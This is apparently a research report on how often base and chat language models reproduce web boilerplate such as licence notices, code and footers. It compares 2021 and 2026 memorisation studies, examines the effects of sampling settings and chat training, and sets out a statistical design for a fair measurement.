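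### Comparing the 2021 and 2026 figures

The 2026 figures are shares of samples, while the 1.93% for the C4 model is a share of tokens. A minimum share of tokens can be worked out for the newer models, because each counted sample contains at least 50 copied tokens out of a maximum of 256. For OLMo 3, this gives:

0.414 × 50/256 ≈ 8.1%

The minimum for Comma is about 3.5%. Both values are approximate because Barmina and colleagues measured the matches with a different tokeniser from the ones the models use. Even so, both models probably copied a larger share of their output than the C4 model did.

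Code explains much of the increase. A simple test based on features such as import lines, braces and semicolons classified 82% of OLMo 3's unprompted samples and 29% of Comma's as code. Among the remaining samples, 8.7% of OLMo 3's and 10.7% of Comma's had a long match, which corresponds to at least 1.7% and 2.1% of tokens. These minimums are close to the C4 model's 1.93%, but the true rates are probably higher, since many matches will be longer than 50 tokens.

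Starting OLMo 3's samples with one common word, such as "The", reduced the share that looked like code from 82% to 11%. Among samples that didn't look like code, the word hardly affected copying, as 7.7% contained a long match, compared with 8.7% without a prompt. The share of all samples with a long match therefore fell from 41.4% to 8.6% mainly because fewer samples looked like code.

However, excluding code isolates web text only imperfectly. A licence notice at the top of a program counts as boilerplate, but the test would usually discard it with the rest of the file. It also discarded any sample in which fewer than half the characters were letters, which could include price lists and tables.

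### Licences and templates in the newer samples

Barmina and colleagues describe most of the long unprompted matches as duplicated boilerplate, but they use the term "boilerplate" more broadly than this report does. Their examples include coding exercises, ordinary program code, and auction and rental notices from 18th- and 19th-century Danish newspapers. The notices follow set formulas, but they are not text that a website's software added to a page.

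The researchers inspected 100 samples for each model and type of opening. They began with samples that matched the training data from start to finish, then took those with the longest partial matches. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the copied text into categories, and the researchers checked the results. These are the figures for unprompted samples with a match of at least 50 tokens:

| Model and corpus | Samples | Licence or copyright notice | Code | Loop | None of these |
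|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 94 | 50 | 47 | 3 | 30 |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 87 | 16 | 42 | 3 | 40 |
| OLMo 3 32B, Dolma 3 | 100 | 8 | 72 | 2 | 25 |

A sample could count as both code and a licence, so the categories can add up to more than the total. The last column also includes some boilerplate, because templated web pages had no separate category. Comma's copied text included publishers' front matter, dataset citation pages and wiki maintenance pages.

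Comma produced licence or copyright notices in at least 50 of about 10,000 unprompted samples (0.5%), and OLMo 3 did so in at least eight (0.08%). The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers inspected only a small part of the samples with a long match. Comma had nearly 1,800 such samples and OLMo 3 had more than 4,100.

If the inspected samples were typical, licence notices would appear in about 9% of all of Comma's samples (50/94 × 17.7%) and 3% of OLMo 3's (8/100 × 41.4%). These figures are probably too high, because licences are long and have fixed wording, so they should be more common among the longest matches than among those just over 50 tokens.

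The number of times a copied passage occurs in the training data helps a little in identifying boilerplate. In 40% of Comma's samples with a long match and 31% of OLMo 3's, the first 50 tokens of the longest copied passage occurred at least 100 times in the training data. These samples make up 7% of all Comma's samples and 13% of all OLMo 3's. Their copied passages are the best candidates for boilerplate, but popular code and coding exercises can also have hundreds of copies.

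### What cleaner training data have changed

The kind of text that models copy seems to have changed since 2021. Lee and colleagues saw mostly advertisements, while Barmina and colleagues describe typical unprompted matches as licences, code and document templates, and list no cookie notices or shop pages.

Better cleaning may partly explain this, but the choice of sources probably matters at least as much. C4's rule against curly brackets excluded most code and the licences that come with it. Comma's openly licensed sources contain many licences and may have few shop pages. The models also differ in size, and the researchers used different sampling settings, so the results don't show whether cleaner data have reduced the boilerplate rate.

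Repeated passages also remain in the newer corpora. Olmo 3's deduplication removed only repeated passages of at least 500 bytes. A 50-token notice in English takes up roughly 200 to 250 bytes, so repeated copies could remain. Lee and colleagues' stricter procedure would have removed all but one copy.

The 2021 experiment is still the best evidence on the effect of cleaning, because its three models differed mainly in their training data. A modern version would train two copies of the same model, each on web text from a different extractor, then generate samples from both with identical settings and count the boilerplate in each set.

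### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Sampling settings can have an enormous effect on whether a model finishes a notice exactly. Suppose that at every step of a 50-token notice, the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9 and ten other tokens 0.01 each. The chance of completing the notice without an error is:

| Sampling settings | Probability of the correct token at each step | Chance of an exact copy |
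|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no limit | 0.90 | 0.5% |
| Temperature 1, top-k limit of 50 | 0.90 | 0.5% |
| Temperature 0.7, no limit | 0.98 | 45% |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p limit of 0.95 | 1 | 100% |

The top-k limit makes no difference here because all eleven tokens are among the 50 most likely. In the last row, the correct token has a probability above 0.95 after the temperature change, so the top-p limit excludes all the others. This assumes that the program applies the temperature first.

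The two main studies differ in a way similar to the example. Lee and colleagues used a top-k limit of 50, apparently at temperature 1, while Barmina and colleagues used the settings in the last row. The newer settings make exact copying much more likely, so part of the increase since 2021 may come from the settings rather than from the models or their data. Each team used only one combination of settings for its unprompted samples, so the effect of the settings can't be separated from the effects of the models and data.

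Sampling settings can also affect how often a model begins a notice. A low temperature makes the most likely first tokens even more likely, and those tokens lead to some kinds of document more often than others. This may be one reason why over four fifths of OLMo 3's samples looked like code, even though its training data are mostly web pages. A similar effect could be why GPT-2, sampled with a top-k limit of 40, produced many copies of one streaming site's user guidelines.

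A lower temperature usually makes repetition loops more likely too, which can raise the token rate. Loops seem to have been rare in the 2026 samples, since they were the only long matches in just 34 of the 4,170 unprompted OLMo 3 samples with a match of at least 50 tokens. Barmina and colleagues also discarded loops of symbols, such as a vertical bar on every line, but this removed at most 13 of each model's 10,000 unprompted samples.

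### Sample length and position

The length of a sample affects which parts of a page it can include. Pages in C4 average 486 tokens. A 256-token sample that starts at the top of a page that long will contain the menu but stop well before the footer, while a 512-token sample has room for both. Lee and colleagues also trained on randomly chosen 512-token sections of longer pages, so their models could start a sample mid-page and reach the end sooner.

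Base models learn to produce an end-of-text token when a document is finished, such as after a web page's footer. Many programs that generate samples stop there, but others let the model continue, usually into an unrelated document. A 2,000-token sample could contain four average C4 pages, with four menus and four footers, or a single long article with one of each.

An evaluator should therefore keep the end-of-text markers and report a rate per document as well as per sample. Some researchers already publish samples that allow this. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), which is mainly about diffusion language models, prints randomly chosen, unfiltered samples with the markers left in.

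Position within a long text may also matter. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on educational web pages and book passages. Each passage was 8,192 tokens long, the most the models could process at once, and some appeared up to 128 times in the training data. The researchers then gave the models 500 tokens from a passage and compared the most likely continuation with the original.

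The researchers measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which here is the share of the original's tokens that the model reproduces in the same order, allowing for gaps. Unrelated texts score about 0.18. For passages that had appeared 128 times, the largest model scored 0.965 when the 500-token prompt came from the very beginning of the passage. Scores fell sharply when the prompt started even slightly later.

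In another experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated passage with text from randomly chosen books, so the rest of the passage still appeared up to 256 times but after different text. When they prompted the models with part of this repeated text, the largest model scored 0.181 for passages repeated 128 times, about the same as for unrelated texts.

If the same is true of web text, models should copy menus and other text at the top of a page more reliably than footers, which follow a different article each time. Exact copying might also become less common as a sample gets longer, at least until the model begins a new document.

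The comparison has limits, though. A common footer can occur tens of thousands of times, far more often than the book passages, and it is much shorter than the 500 tokens the models had to reproduce. Web pages also vary in length, so the same footer appears in many positions during training. And the prompts in the second experiment left out the earlier text, whereas a footer in an unprompted sample comes after an article, as it did in training.

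Xu and colleagues also found that models often became repetitive when they failed to recall a passage. They measured repetition by dividing the number of different tokens in a continuation by the total number. The original passages scored about 0.54. The smallest model's continuations scored 0.52 for passages it had seen 128 times and 0.23 for those it had seen once. The researchers always chose the most likely next token, which encourages loops, so the effect may be weaker with random sampling.

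These two effects could work in opposite directions in long samples, where a model might copy fewer notices exactly but use more tokens repeating the ones it begins. No published study seems to have measured either effect in unprompted samples of several thousand tokens.

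## How do chat models compare with base models?

Nobody appears to have compared how much boilerplate a base model and its chat version generate. Researchers have measured how much of chat models' output matches text on the web, and in a large 2024 test the average ranged from about 7% to 15%, depending on the model. Most of the matches were probably short stock phrases, and none of the published examples from the models is a menu, footer or cookie notice. In the clearest comparison of a base model with its chat version, the chat version copied less, but an earlier study of other models found the opposite.

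### Overlap with the web in ordinary answers

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) measured how much existing text chat models reproduce when users make ordinary requests. The study used 3,696 prompts for 15 tasks, five each in creative, explanatory and argumentative writing. A thousand prompts came from a Reddit forum for short stories and another thousand from one for simple explanations. The rest were for film reviews, encyclopedia articles, satire, letters of recommendation and other pieces. No task was to write a shop page or a legal notice, so there was little need for boilerplate in the responses.

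The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. All date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models. The researchers calculated overlap rates in characters rather than tokens. They searched for matches of at least 50 characters in a proxy corpus of 10 terabytes of web text from up to March 2022. They subtracted from a match's length any part that also appeared in the prompt, because the model could have copied it.

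The average overlap rate was lowest for Gemini, at about 7%, and highest for Claude 3 Opus, at just over 15%. Every Claude and Llama model exceeded 10%. These figures are for a temperature of 0.7, and the rates were only marginally higher at 0. Temperature probably matters less here than for long notices because a 50-character string is only about 12 tokens.

Overlap varied more by task than by model. Encyclopedia articles had an average overlap rate of over 27%, while half of the short stories had no 50-character match. News articles about events from before a model's training cut-off had almost twice the overlap of articles about later events, so the models were not just using phrases common to all news writing.

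The averages give each task equal weight, so the 20 encyclopedia prompts count as much as the 1,000 short-story prompts. The encyclopedia prompts make up 0.5% of all prompts but add about 1.8 percentage points to the average overlap rate. A different mix of tasks could therefore give a very different figure. Aerni and colleagues also searched 72,839 replies from two public collections of conversations to check their results against real use. They found similar rates, although the models were older and the sample excluded replies shorter than 500 characters.

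Almost every text contained a match of 30 characters, but only about 2.5% contained one of 100 characters and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

### Human writers and plagiarism

Human writing on the same subjects generally overlapped with the web less than the models' writing did. Aerni and colleagues collected 1,000 stories, 1,000 explanations and 4,388 film reviews that people had posted after the models' training cut-offs. In all three groups, the median human text had no match of 50 characters, while the models' median was as high as 7.5%.

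Film reviews were an exception when the researchers compared averages instead of medians. The human reviews had an average overlap rate of over 7%, higher than the models', partly because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews with an overlap of at least 80%, the researchers found that 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site and 21 were copies from elsewhere.

These 135 reviews are 3.1% of the total, so they can account for at most about three of the seven percentage points. The rest comes from reviews with less overlap, which the researchers did not check by hand. Some of those may be partly copied too, so the figure does not reliably show how often honest reviewers repeat existing phrases.

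### What the matches contain

The paper's appendix lists ten randomly chosen 50-character matches for each of 13 models, the original 11 and two versions of OpenAI's o1. Many are stock phrases from fiction and reviews, such as "The sun was setting, casting long shadows across" and "a must-see for anyone interested in World War II". Others state facts, and a few are distinctive, such as a fragment about the frequency of microwaves that appeared on only a handful of web pages.

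None of the 130 strings looks like part of a menu, footer or legal notice. With a sample of this size, boilerplate could still make up as much as 2.3% of such matches. If the same limit applied to all the overlapping text, boilerplate strings of at least 50 characters would make up at most about 0.3% of Claude 3 Opus's output (2.3% of 15%). This estimate is rough because the sample includes only matches of exactly 50 characters, and a complete cookie notice would be longer.

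The appendix also gives the longest match for each model. Nine of the 13 matches are code, configuration files or terminal output, and the other four are prose. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. When asked for a tutorial on setting up the web server Nginx, Claude 3 Haiku wrote 1,024 characters of what looks like a standard Nginx configuration file, which is boilerplate in the programming sense but not web boilerplate.

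Some matches combine several sources. Aerni and colleagues show a tutorial on changing a tyre that contains passages from two online guides, one by the manufacturer Bridgestone. Both passages come from the instructions rather than the surrounding page. Generated news articles often included real quotations, sometimes attributed to the wrong speaker. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attributed a sentence from OpenAI's founding announcement to Elon Musk. The appendix also contains the template text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet", which comes from a human writer.

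Boilerplate therefore seems scarce in these answers, but the printed examples can't show how scarce. Aerni and colleagues have released the models' answers along with all the matches, so an evaluator could fairly easily count template patterns in them. Nobody appears to have published such a count. The researchers discarded answers that opened with phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", so the released answers would reveal little about refusals, though refusals are not web boilerplate anyway.

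### Telling a model to be original

Aerni and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. It included an instruction to write text that nobody could find online. The Llama models' average overlap rate fell from around 16% to around 6%, and the GPT and Claude rates fell by at least three percentage points. A general assistant prompt that didn't mention originality, adapted from the one Anthropic used in its chat product, also lowered the rates slightly.

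The general prompt had little effect on matches longer than about 100 characters. Models told to be original still occasionally reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters. A boilerplate notice is more like these long matches than like a stock phrase, so a system prompt could lower a model's overlap rate considerably without changing how often it writes notices.

### Why 15% and 1.93% can't be compared

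The rate for Claude 3 Opus is almost eight times the 1.93% that Lee and colleagues found for unprompted samples from a base model trained on C4. But the two figures measure quite different things:

| | Claude 3 Opus | Base model trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Just over 15% of characters | 1.93% of tokens |
| Shortest match counted | 50 characters | 50 tokens, or roughly 150 to 250 characters |
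| Text searched | A proxy corpus | Training data |
| Prompt | Writing tasks | None |
| Average | Each task has equal weight | Each token has equal weight |

The minimum match length affects the overlap rate far more than the choice between counting characters and counting tokens, which makes little difference. Suppose a 2,000-character answer contains five separate 60-character stock phrases that all appear online. Its overlap rate is 15% (300/2,000) with a minimum of 50 characters and zero with a minimum of 50 tokens.

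The 2.5% of texts with a match of 100 characters give a rough idea of how the chat models would score with a longer minimum match length. If all the texts were equally long and these were copied in full, 2.5% of the output would be in matches of that length. Most of them probably contained only one or two such passages, so the true share is likely well below 1%. With a minimum of 50 tokens, it would be lower still, and so below the base model's 1.93%.

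A lower copying rate in chat models wouldn't prove that chat training reduces copying, because the proxy search will have missed some copies and the prompts could also explain the difference. Barmina and colleagues found that base models copied far less when prompted with an everyday sentence than when given no prompt, and a writing task may have a similar effect on a chat model.

### Base and chat versions of the same model

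To isolate the effect of chat training, researchers have to give the same tests to a base model and its chat version. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) did this with the base model Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Tulu 3, a chat model built on it. Tulu 3's developers trained the first version on example answers. They made the full version by training the first one further on preferences between answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

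In two of the tests, the models received the opening of a passage from the web or a book. Chen and colleagues counted the passage as reproduced if the continuation had a ROUGE-L score above 0.5. In the other tests, the models wrote stories, poems and speeches, and the researchers calculated the share of 11-grams that also appeared in the Pile.

| Test | Base model | After training on example answers | Full chat model |
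|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages reproduced | 33.4% | 22.1% | 19.9% |
| Book passages reproduced | 16.0% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 11-grams found in the Pile, stories | 17.3% | 19.8% | 7.5% |
| 11-grams found in the Pile, poems | 12.4% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| 11-grams found in the Pile, speeches | 22.3% | 23.3% | 16.8% |

The full chat model copied less than the base model in every test, but the stages of training had different effects. Training on example answers produced most of the drop for web and book passages, yet slightly increased the overlap in stories and speeches. Most of the drop in creative writing came from the later training. (The paper gives an average of 15.0% for creative writing after the first stage, but the three figures in the table average 16.7%.)

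The base model's results also help explain the gap between 15% and 1.93%. An 11-gram is about as long as the 50-character strings that Aerni and colleagues counted. On average, 17.3% of the base model's 11-grams appeared in the Pile, so a base model can also have a high overlap rate when short matches count.

The chat model seems to have kept much of what the base model memorised. When asked for the openings of well-known books and poems, the full chat model gave a close match 28.0% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the base model. A chat model might also be able to recite a cookie notice when asked but rarely write one otherwise. No one has tested this, because Chen and colleagues did not separate boilerplate from other web text.

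A system prompt against copying reduced Tulu 3's average in creative writing only from 8.7% to 8.4%, although Aerni and colleagues found that such a prompt had a large effect on Llama 3.1's own chat versions. The average fell more, to 5.5%, after Chen and colleagues gave Tulu 3 additional training to prefer paraphrases to passages it had memorised.

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) found that chat training increased overlap with a reference corpus. It compared GPT, Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained further on human feedback, using a creativity index that is higher when fewer of a text's n-grams appear in the corpus. The index was an average of 30.1% lower after that training. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for Tulu 3, where the same kind of index was 24% higher for the full model than for the base model.

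The two studies tested different models with different chat training. The training method could explain why their results disagree, as the mixed results for Tulu 3's two stages suggest, but neither study tested this, so it would be unwise to assume that chat models in general copy less than base models.

### Repeated sentence patterns

Much chat output seems repetitive even when the words are new. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* by replacing each word with its part of speech, such as noun or adjective, and looking for sequences that recurred across a model's texts. They called these sequences syntactic templates. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" has the same pattern as "a humorous insight into the perceived class".

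When chat models summarised film reviews, an average of 95% of the summaries contained at least one common six-word pattern, compared with 38% of the human texts. Length accounts for part of this difference. In a test with news, 98.4% of the original articles contained such a pattern, a higher share than in any model's summaries of them. The chat version of OLMo-7B used 0.041 patterns per word in its film summaries, compared with 0.040 for human writers.

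Shaib and colleagues then searched for OLMo's patterns among the 50,000 most common six-word patterns in a 10-billion-token sample of its pre-training data. They found 75% of OLMo's patterns there, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. The paper's abstract gives 76% and 35%, and describes the second figure as a share of human-written text. In either version, the method probably explains some of the gap, because the researchers selected patterns that were frequent in the output, and patterns that are frequent in one large body of English are likely to be frequent in another.

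These patterns are recurring grammatical structures, not web boilerplate. "All rights reserved" has the same pattern as "some windows broken", so a search by part of speech can't distinguish a copyright line from a description of damage. If these patterns counted as boilerplate, almost every film summary would too, including summaries that share no wording with any web page.

The method can still help find templates with slots if the evaluator also compares the wording. In another test, Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo-7B the first 50 tokens of passages that were very common in its training data. The continuation matched the original word for word in 5.3% of cases and matched its parts of speech in 6.4%. In one of the additional matches, a sentence about average industrial rents in Peterson, the model changed only the prices and the class of building. Exact search often misses this kind of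 web boilerplate.

Newer work confirms that chat training affects style. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared eight base models with their chat versions by counting how many grammatical rules each reply shared with the previous turn in a conversation. The chat version's replies shared more rules in all eight pairs. The base models were close to the human level, while every chat model exceeded it. The chat models' replies also shared more rules with unrelated turns, which suggests they relied more on common constructions. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a base version of Llama 3.1 performed best overall in a comparison with human English. Neither result shows whether the chat models wrote more or less boilerplate.

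### Chat models without a prompt

An unprompted sample from a chat model can begin with a start-of-text token alone or with the part of the chat template that opens the user's turn. The two methods produce very different text.

A chat model given only a start-of-text token can still write like a base model. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, this way, and the first three samples began with the title of a medical trial, an account of the Cinderella story and a Python program. The researchers used samples like these to help the model keep its old abilities while it learned to write a hardware description language. With one of their two training methods, the samples worked as well as real text from Olmo 3's training data, which suggests they were a reasonable substitute for pre-training text. The researchers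 did not measure how much boilerplate the samples contained.

Shaib and colleagues also sampled the chat version of OLMo-7B from a start-of-text token. Depending on the settings, 71% to 77% of these samples contained a common six-word pattern, compared with 96% to 98% of the film summaries, so some of the chat model's repetitive style seems to come from the task. When the program always chose the most likely token, 100% of the samples contained such a pattern. Those samples should all be identical, since they have the same start and no randomness, so a boilerplate rate measured on them would be either 0% or 100%.

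If the prompt instead contains only the opening of the user's turn, the model writes a question. *Magpie* (2024) used this method to create training examples. The researchers gave models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct only the markers that come before a user's message, let each model write the message, and then had it answer. The resulting examples were good enough to train other chat models. Marek and colleagues warn that this may not work reliably with every chat model, because developers often train these models to predict only the assistant's replies.

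Boilerplate is probably less common in samples generated with the chat template than in samples that begin with a start-of-text token, because the template tends to draw out text like the model's later training examples. The exception would be where the training conversations include users who pasted whole web pages into their questions. No published study seems to have searched either kind of sample for boilerplate.

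## How would one measure the difference between base, chat and long unprompted samples fairly?

A fair comparison would sample the base and chat versions of one model with the same settings and change one thing at a time. The study proposed here would do this with about 9,500 samples per condition. A small team could run it with public models and data, and most of the work would be reading the samples.

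### Choosing a model

The model's training data should be public, so that the team can check what wording the model has seen. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases and classed 14 as open source or reproducible, including releases of Pythia, OLMo, Apertus, Marin and K2. All 14 met the audit's standard for making the training data replicable, but none fully documented the mix of languages, and only three fully documented the mix of domains. The team would have to look at the data to learn how much of a corpus comes from shops or news sites.

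Olmo 3 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is probably the best choice for this comparison. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists its base model, its final chat model and two versions in between, all of which anyone can download without asking for access. Ai2 also published the training data for both the base and chat models.

The drawback is that the finished base model was already trained on some chat data. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers followed the main training run with 100 billion tokens of selected text, of which about 6% was instructions with answers and 8% was worked reasoning. They released checkpoints from the end of each stage, so the team could also sample the model from before it was trained on this text.

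Other recent families are less suitable:

- **K2-Horizon** has six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, four of which share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. Xing (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, reports that the developers generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic training text, so the models may have seen less web boilerplate than models trained mainly on crawled pages. Availability also needs checking. Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found the promised training data still missing a day after the models came out, though Xing's later paper includes them in the release.
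- **Instella-MoE** has 16 billion parameters. Its developers released checkpoints from every major stage, according to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), but the final version is a reasoning model, whose reasoning the team would have to count separately from its answers.
- **Olmicro** consists of five small base models trained with the same recipe. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* offers 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, which would be useful for studying how boilerplate changes with model size and training, but no chat versions.

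A team that wants an existing index could choose OLMo 2 32B instead, because Liu and colleagues have already indexed the full training data of its chat version for OLMoTrace. For Olmo 3, Barmina and colleagues have shown that searching the corpus is feasible. It would take less compute to index the 150-billion-token sample that Ai2 provides, which is about 2.5% of the full training mix. If the sample is random, a notice with 3,000 copies in the full mix would appear in it about 76 times, but a notice with 20 copies would be missing 60% of the time.

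Neither corpus is suitable for counting websites, because Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates and then repeated some of the best web pages up to seven times. The team could use the Common Crawl releases in infini-gram mini instead.

### Conditions and comparisons

An obvious design would compare unprompted samples from the base model with the chat model's answers to ordinary requests. However, this changes the training, the chat template and the request all at once. Sampling the chat model from a start-of-text token alone makes it possible to separate them:

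| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Base, unprompted | A start-of-text token |
| Base, neutral opening | A start-of-text token and a word or phrase such as "Actually," |
| Chat, unprompted | A start-of-text token, without the chat template |
| Chat, empty conversation | The chat template with an empty user message |
| Chat, ordinary request | The chat template with a user's request |

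The team can then measure each effect by comparing two conditions:

| Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Chat training | Base, unprompted and chat, unprompted |
| Chat template | Chat, unprompted and chat, empty conversation |
| Request | Chat, empty conversation and chat, ordinary request |
| Neutral opening | Base, unprompted and base, neutral opening |
| Length | The first 256 tokens and the first 2,048 tokens of the same samples |

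The first three effects add up to the difference between unprompted base samples and ordinary chat answers. Suppose the document rate is 3.0% for the unprompted base model, 2.0% for the unprompted chat model, 0.8% for the empty conversation and 0.5% for ordinary requests. The total drop is 2.5 percentage points, of which chat training accounts for 1.0, the template for 1.2 and the requests for 0.3.

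This split depends on the order of the steps, since chat training may have a different effect when the prompt contains a request. As a check, the team could give both models the same requests as plain text, without the template.

The team should take the requests from real conversations, use each one only once, and leave out any that ask for boilerplate, such as a privacy policy. For the neutral openings, it could reuse the 36 from Kwon and Zou, with about 264 samples per opening.

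All conditions should use the same sampling settings. A temperature of 1 with no top-k or top-p limit is the natural choice because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A smaller second run at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 would allow a comparison with Barmina and colleagues' results.

### Short and long samples

The team can use the first 256 tokens of each 2,048-token sample instead of generating short samples separately, because the length limit doesn't affect which tokens the model chooses. Five conditions with 9,500 samples each come to at most 97 million tokens, about a tenth of what Nasr and colleagues generated from each of their models.

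For the main result, the team should cut every sample at its first end-of-text or end-of-turn marker, so that each contains a single document or answer. In the two base conditions, the program should keep generating past the marker, up to 2,048 tokens, and save the extra text for a separate analysis. Some models use the same token to start and end documents, so the program must not mistake the start-of-text token for an end marker.

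Long chat samples are harder to get because a chat model usually finishes answering an ordinary request well before 2,048 tokens and may respond to an empty message with only a greeting. The team could repeat the requests with an instruction to write about 1,500 words, but this changes the request as well as the length. Comparing the first 256 tokens of both sets of answers would show whether the instruction affects the boilerplate rate. For the empty conversation, the team could let the model write both sides until it reaches the limit and count the user's turns separately.

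### Combining the detectors

Each sample would go through two automatic detectors, one that searches for template patterns and one that searches the crawl for passages of at least 50 tokens that appear on many websites.

Labellers would then read every flagged sample and a random selection of the rest. For one condition, the result might look like this:

| Flagged by | Samples | Read | With boilerplate | Estimate for the group |
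|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 60 | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Patterns only | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Corpus search only | 250 | 250 | 40 | 40 |
| Neither | 9,100 | 1,000 | 2 | 18 |

Scaling the two misses up to 18 brings the total to 142 of 9,500 samples, a document rate of 1.5%. The margin of error is roughly ±0.35 percentage points. It would be about ±0.25 if labellers had read every sample, but they read only some of the unflagged ones.

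Each labeller would need about 23 hours to read these 1,400 samples, at one minute per 256-token sample. Complete long samples could take eight times as long, so labellers might read the flagged passages in those in context and only a few hundred unflagged samples in full.

The labellers should receive samples from all conditions in random order, without knowing which detector flagged them. They will still recognise many chat answers by their style, so they can't be completely blind to the condition.

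### Scoring disagreement between labellers

Two people should label each sample independently, and a third should decide where they differ. Reviewing someone else's labels is not a substitute. Islam and Zaman did not calculate agreement in their audit because the second author reviewed the first author's records instead of judging independently.

When boilerplate is rare, the share of samples on which labellers agree is almost always high. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 randomly chosen samples:

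| | Second labeller: boilerplate | Second labeller: none |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: boilerplate | 8 | 6 |
| First labeller: none | 6 | 980 |

They agree on 98.8% of the samples, but mostly because nearly all the samples are clean. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

*κ* = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned the same number of each label at random. Each labeller found boilerplate in 1.4% of samples, so *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.014² + 0.986², or 0.9724. Kappa is therefore (0.988 − 0.9724)/(1 − 0.9724), or about 0.57, which is mediocre.

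In this example, the labellers' disagreement matters more than the sampling error. The rate is 0.8% if we count only the samples in which both labellers found boilerplate, and 2.0% if we count those in which either did. A practice round of perhaps 200 samples, excluded from the results, would let the labellers settle borderline cases such as affiliate disclosures.

For token rates, labellers also have to agree on where boilerplate starts and ends. A simple measure of agreement is the number of tokens both labellers marked divided by the number at least one marked. If one labeller marks a 12-token footer and the other also includes six tokens of links before it, the score is 12/18, or 0.67.

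### How many samples?

To estimate a document rate *p* to within *d* with 95% confidence, the number of samples needed is approximately:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002², or about 9,500.

Detecting a difference between two conditions can take fewer samples. The usual standards are a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance (the power) of detecting one that does. For rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, each condition needs:

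*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

| Rates to tell apart | Samples per condition |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 3% | 770 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

These numbers hold only if every label is correct. If the team relied on a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, true rates of 1% and 2% would appear as about 1.8% and 2.6%. Telling them apart would then take about 5,400 samples per condition instead of 2,300. Reading only some of the unflagged samples also raises the number needed.

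Testing several differences increases the chance that at least one is a false alarm. The simplest remedy for the four comparisons between conditions is to divide the 5% significance threshold by four. This raises the number of samples needed to distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate to about 3,300 per condition, well below the planned 9,500.

### Error bars for token rates

The formulas above treat each sample as one independent observation. Tokens within a sample are not independent, because a model that has written "All rights" will very probably write "reserved" next, so a 60-token notice counts as one event rather than 60.

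Suppose 10 of 1,000 samples each contain a 60-token notice, and every sample is 200 tokens long. The token rate is 600/200,000, or 0.3%. Treating the tokens as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.28% to 0.32%, which is far too narrow for a result based on ten notices.

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, avoids this problem if the team resamples whole samples:

1. Draw 1,000 samples at random from the original 1,000, allowing the same one to come up more than once.
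2. Divide the boilerplate tokens in this new set by all its tokens.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the example, the interval is about 0.12% to 0.51%, roughly eight times as wide. When comparing short and long texts, the program should draw each long sample together with its first 256 tokens, since the two share text.

Samples that begin with the same neutral opening may also resemble each other. To draw conclusions about neutral openings in general, the team should resample the 36 openings first and then the samples within each.

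The bootstrap fails when no boilerplate is found, because every resampled set also gives a rate of zero. In that case, the upper 95% limit for the document rate is about 3/*n*, or 0.03% for 9,500 fully read samples. None of these intervals accounts for differences between training runs, so a result for one pair of models doesn't show what chat training does in general.

### Rates by length and position

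Because the document rate rises with sample length, it can hide a fall in the density of boilerplate. Suppose 9,500 samples have 95 pieces of boilerplate in their first 256 tokens and 380 in their first 2,048, with no more than one piece per sample. If all the samples reach the limit, the results are:

| Length | Document rate | Pieces per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First 256 tokens | 1% | 0.039 |
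| First 2,048 tokens | 4% | 0.020 |

The document rate is four times as high for the long samples, but boilerplate is only half as dense. The team should therefore report both measures, along with the token rate for several token ranges, such as 1–256, 257–512, 513–1,024 and 1,025–2,048.

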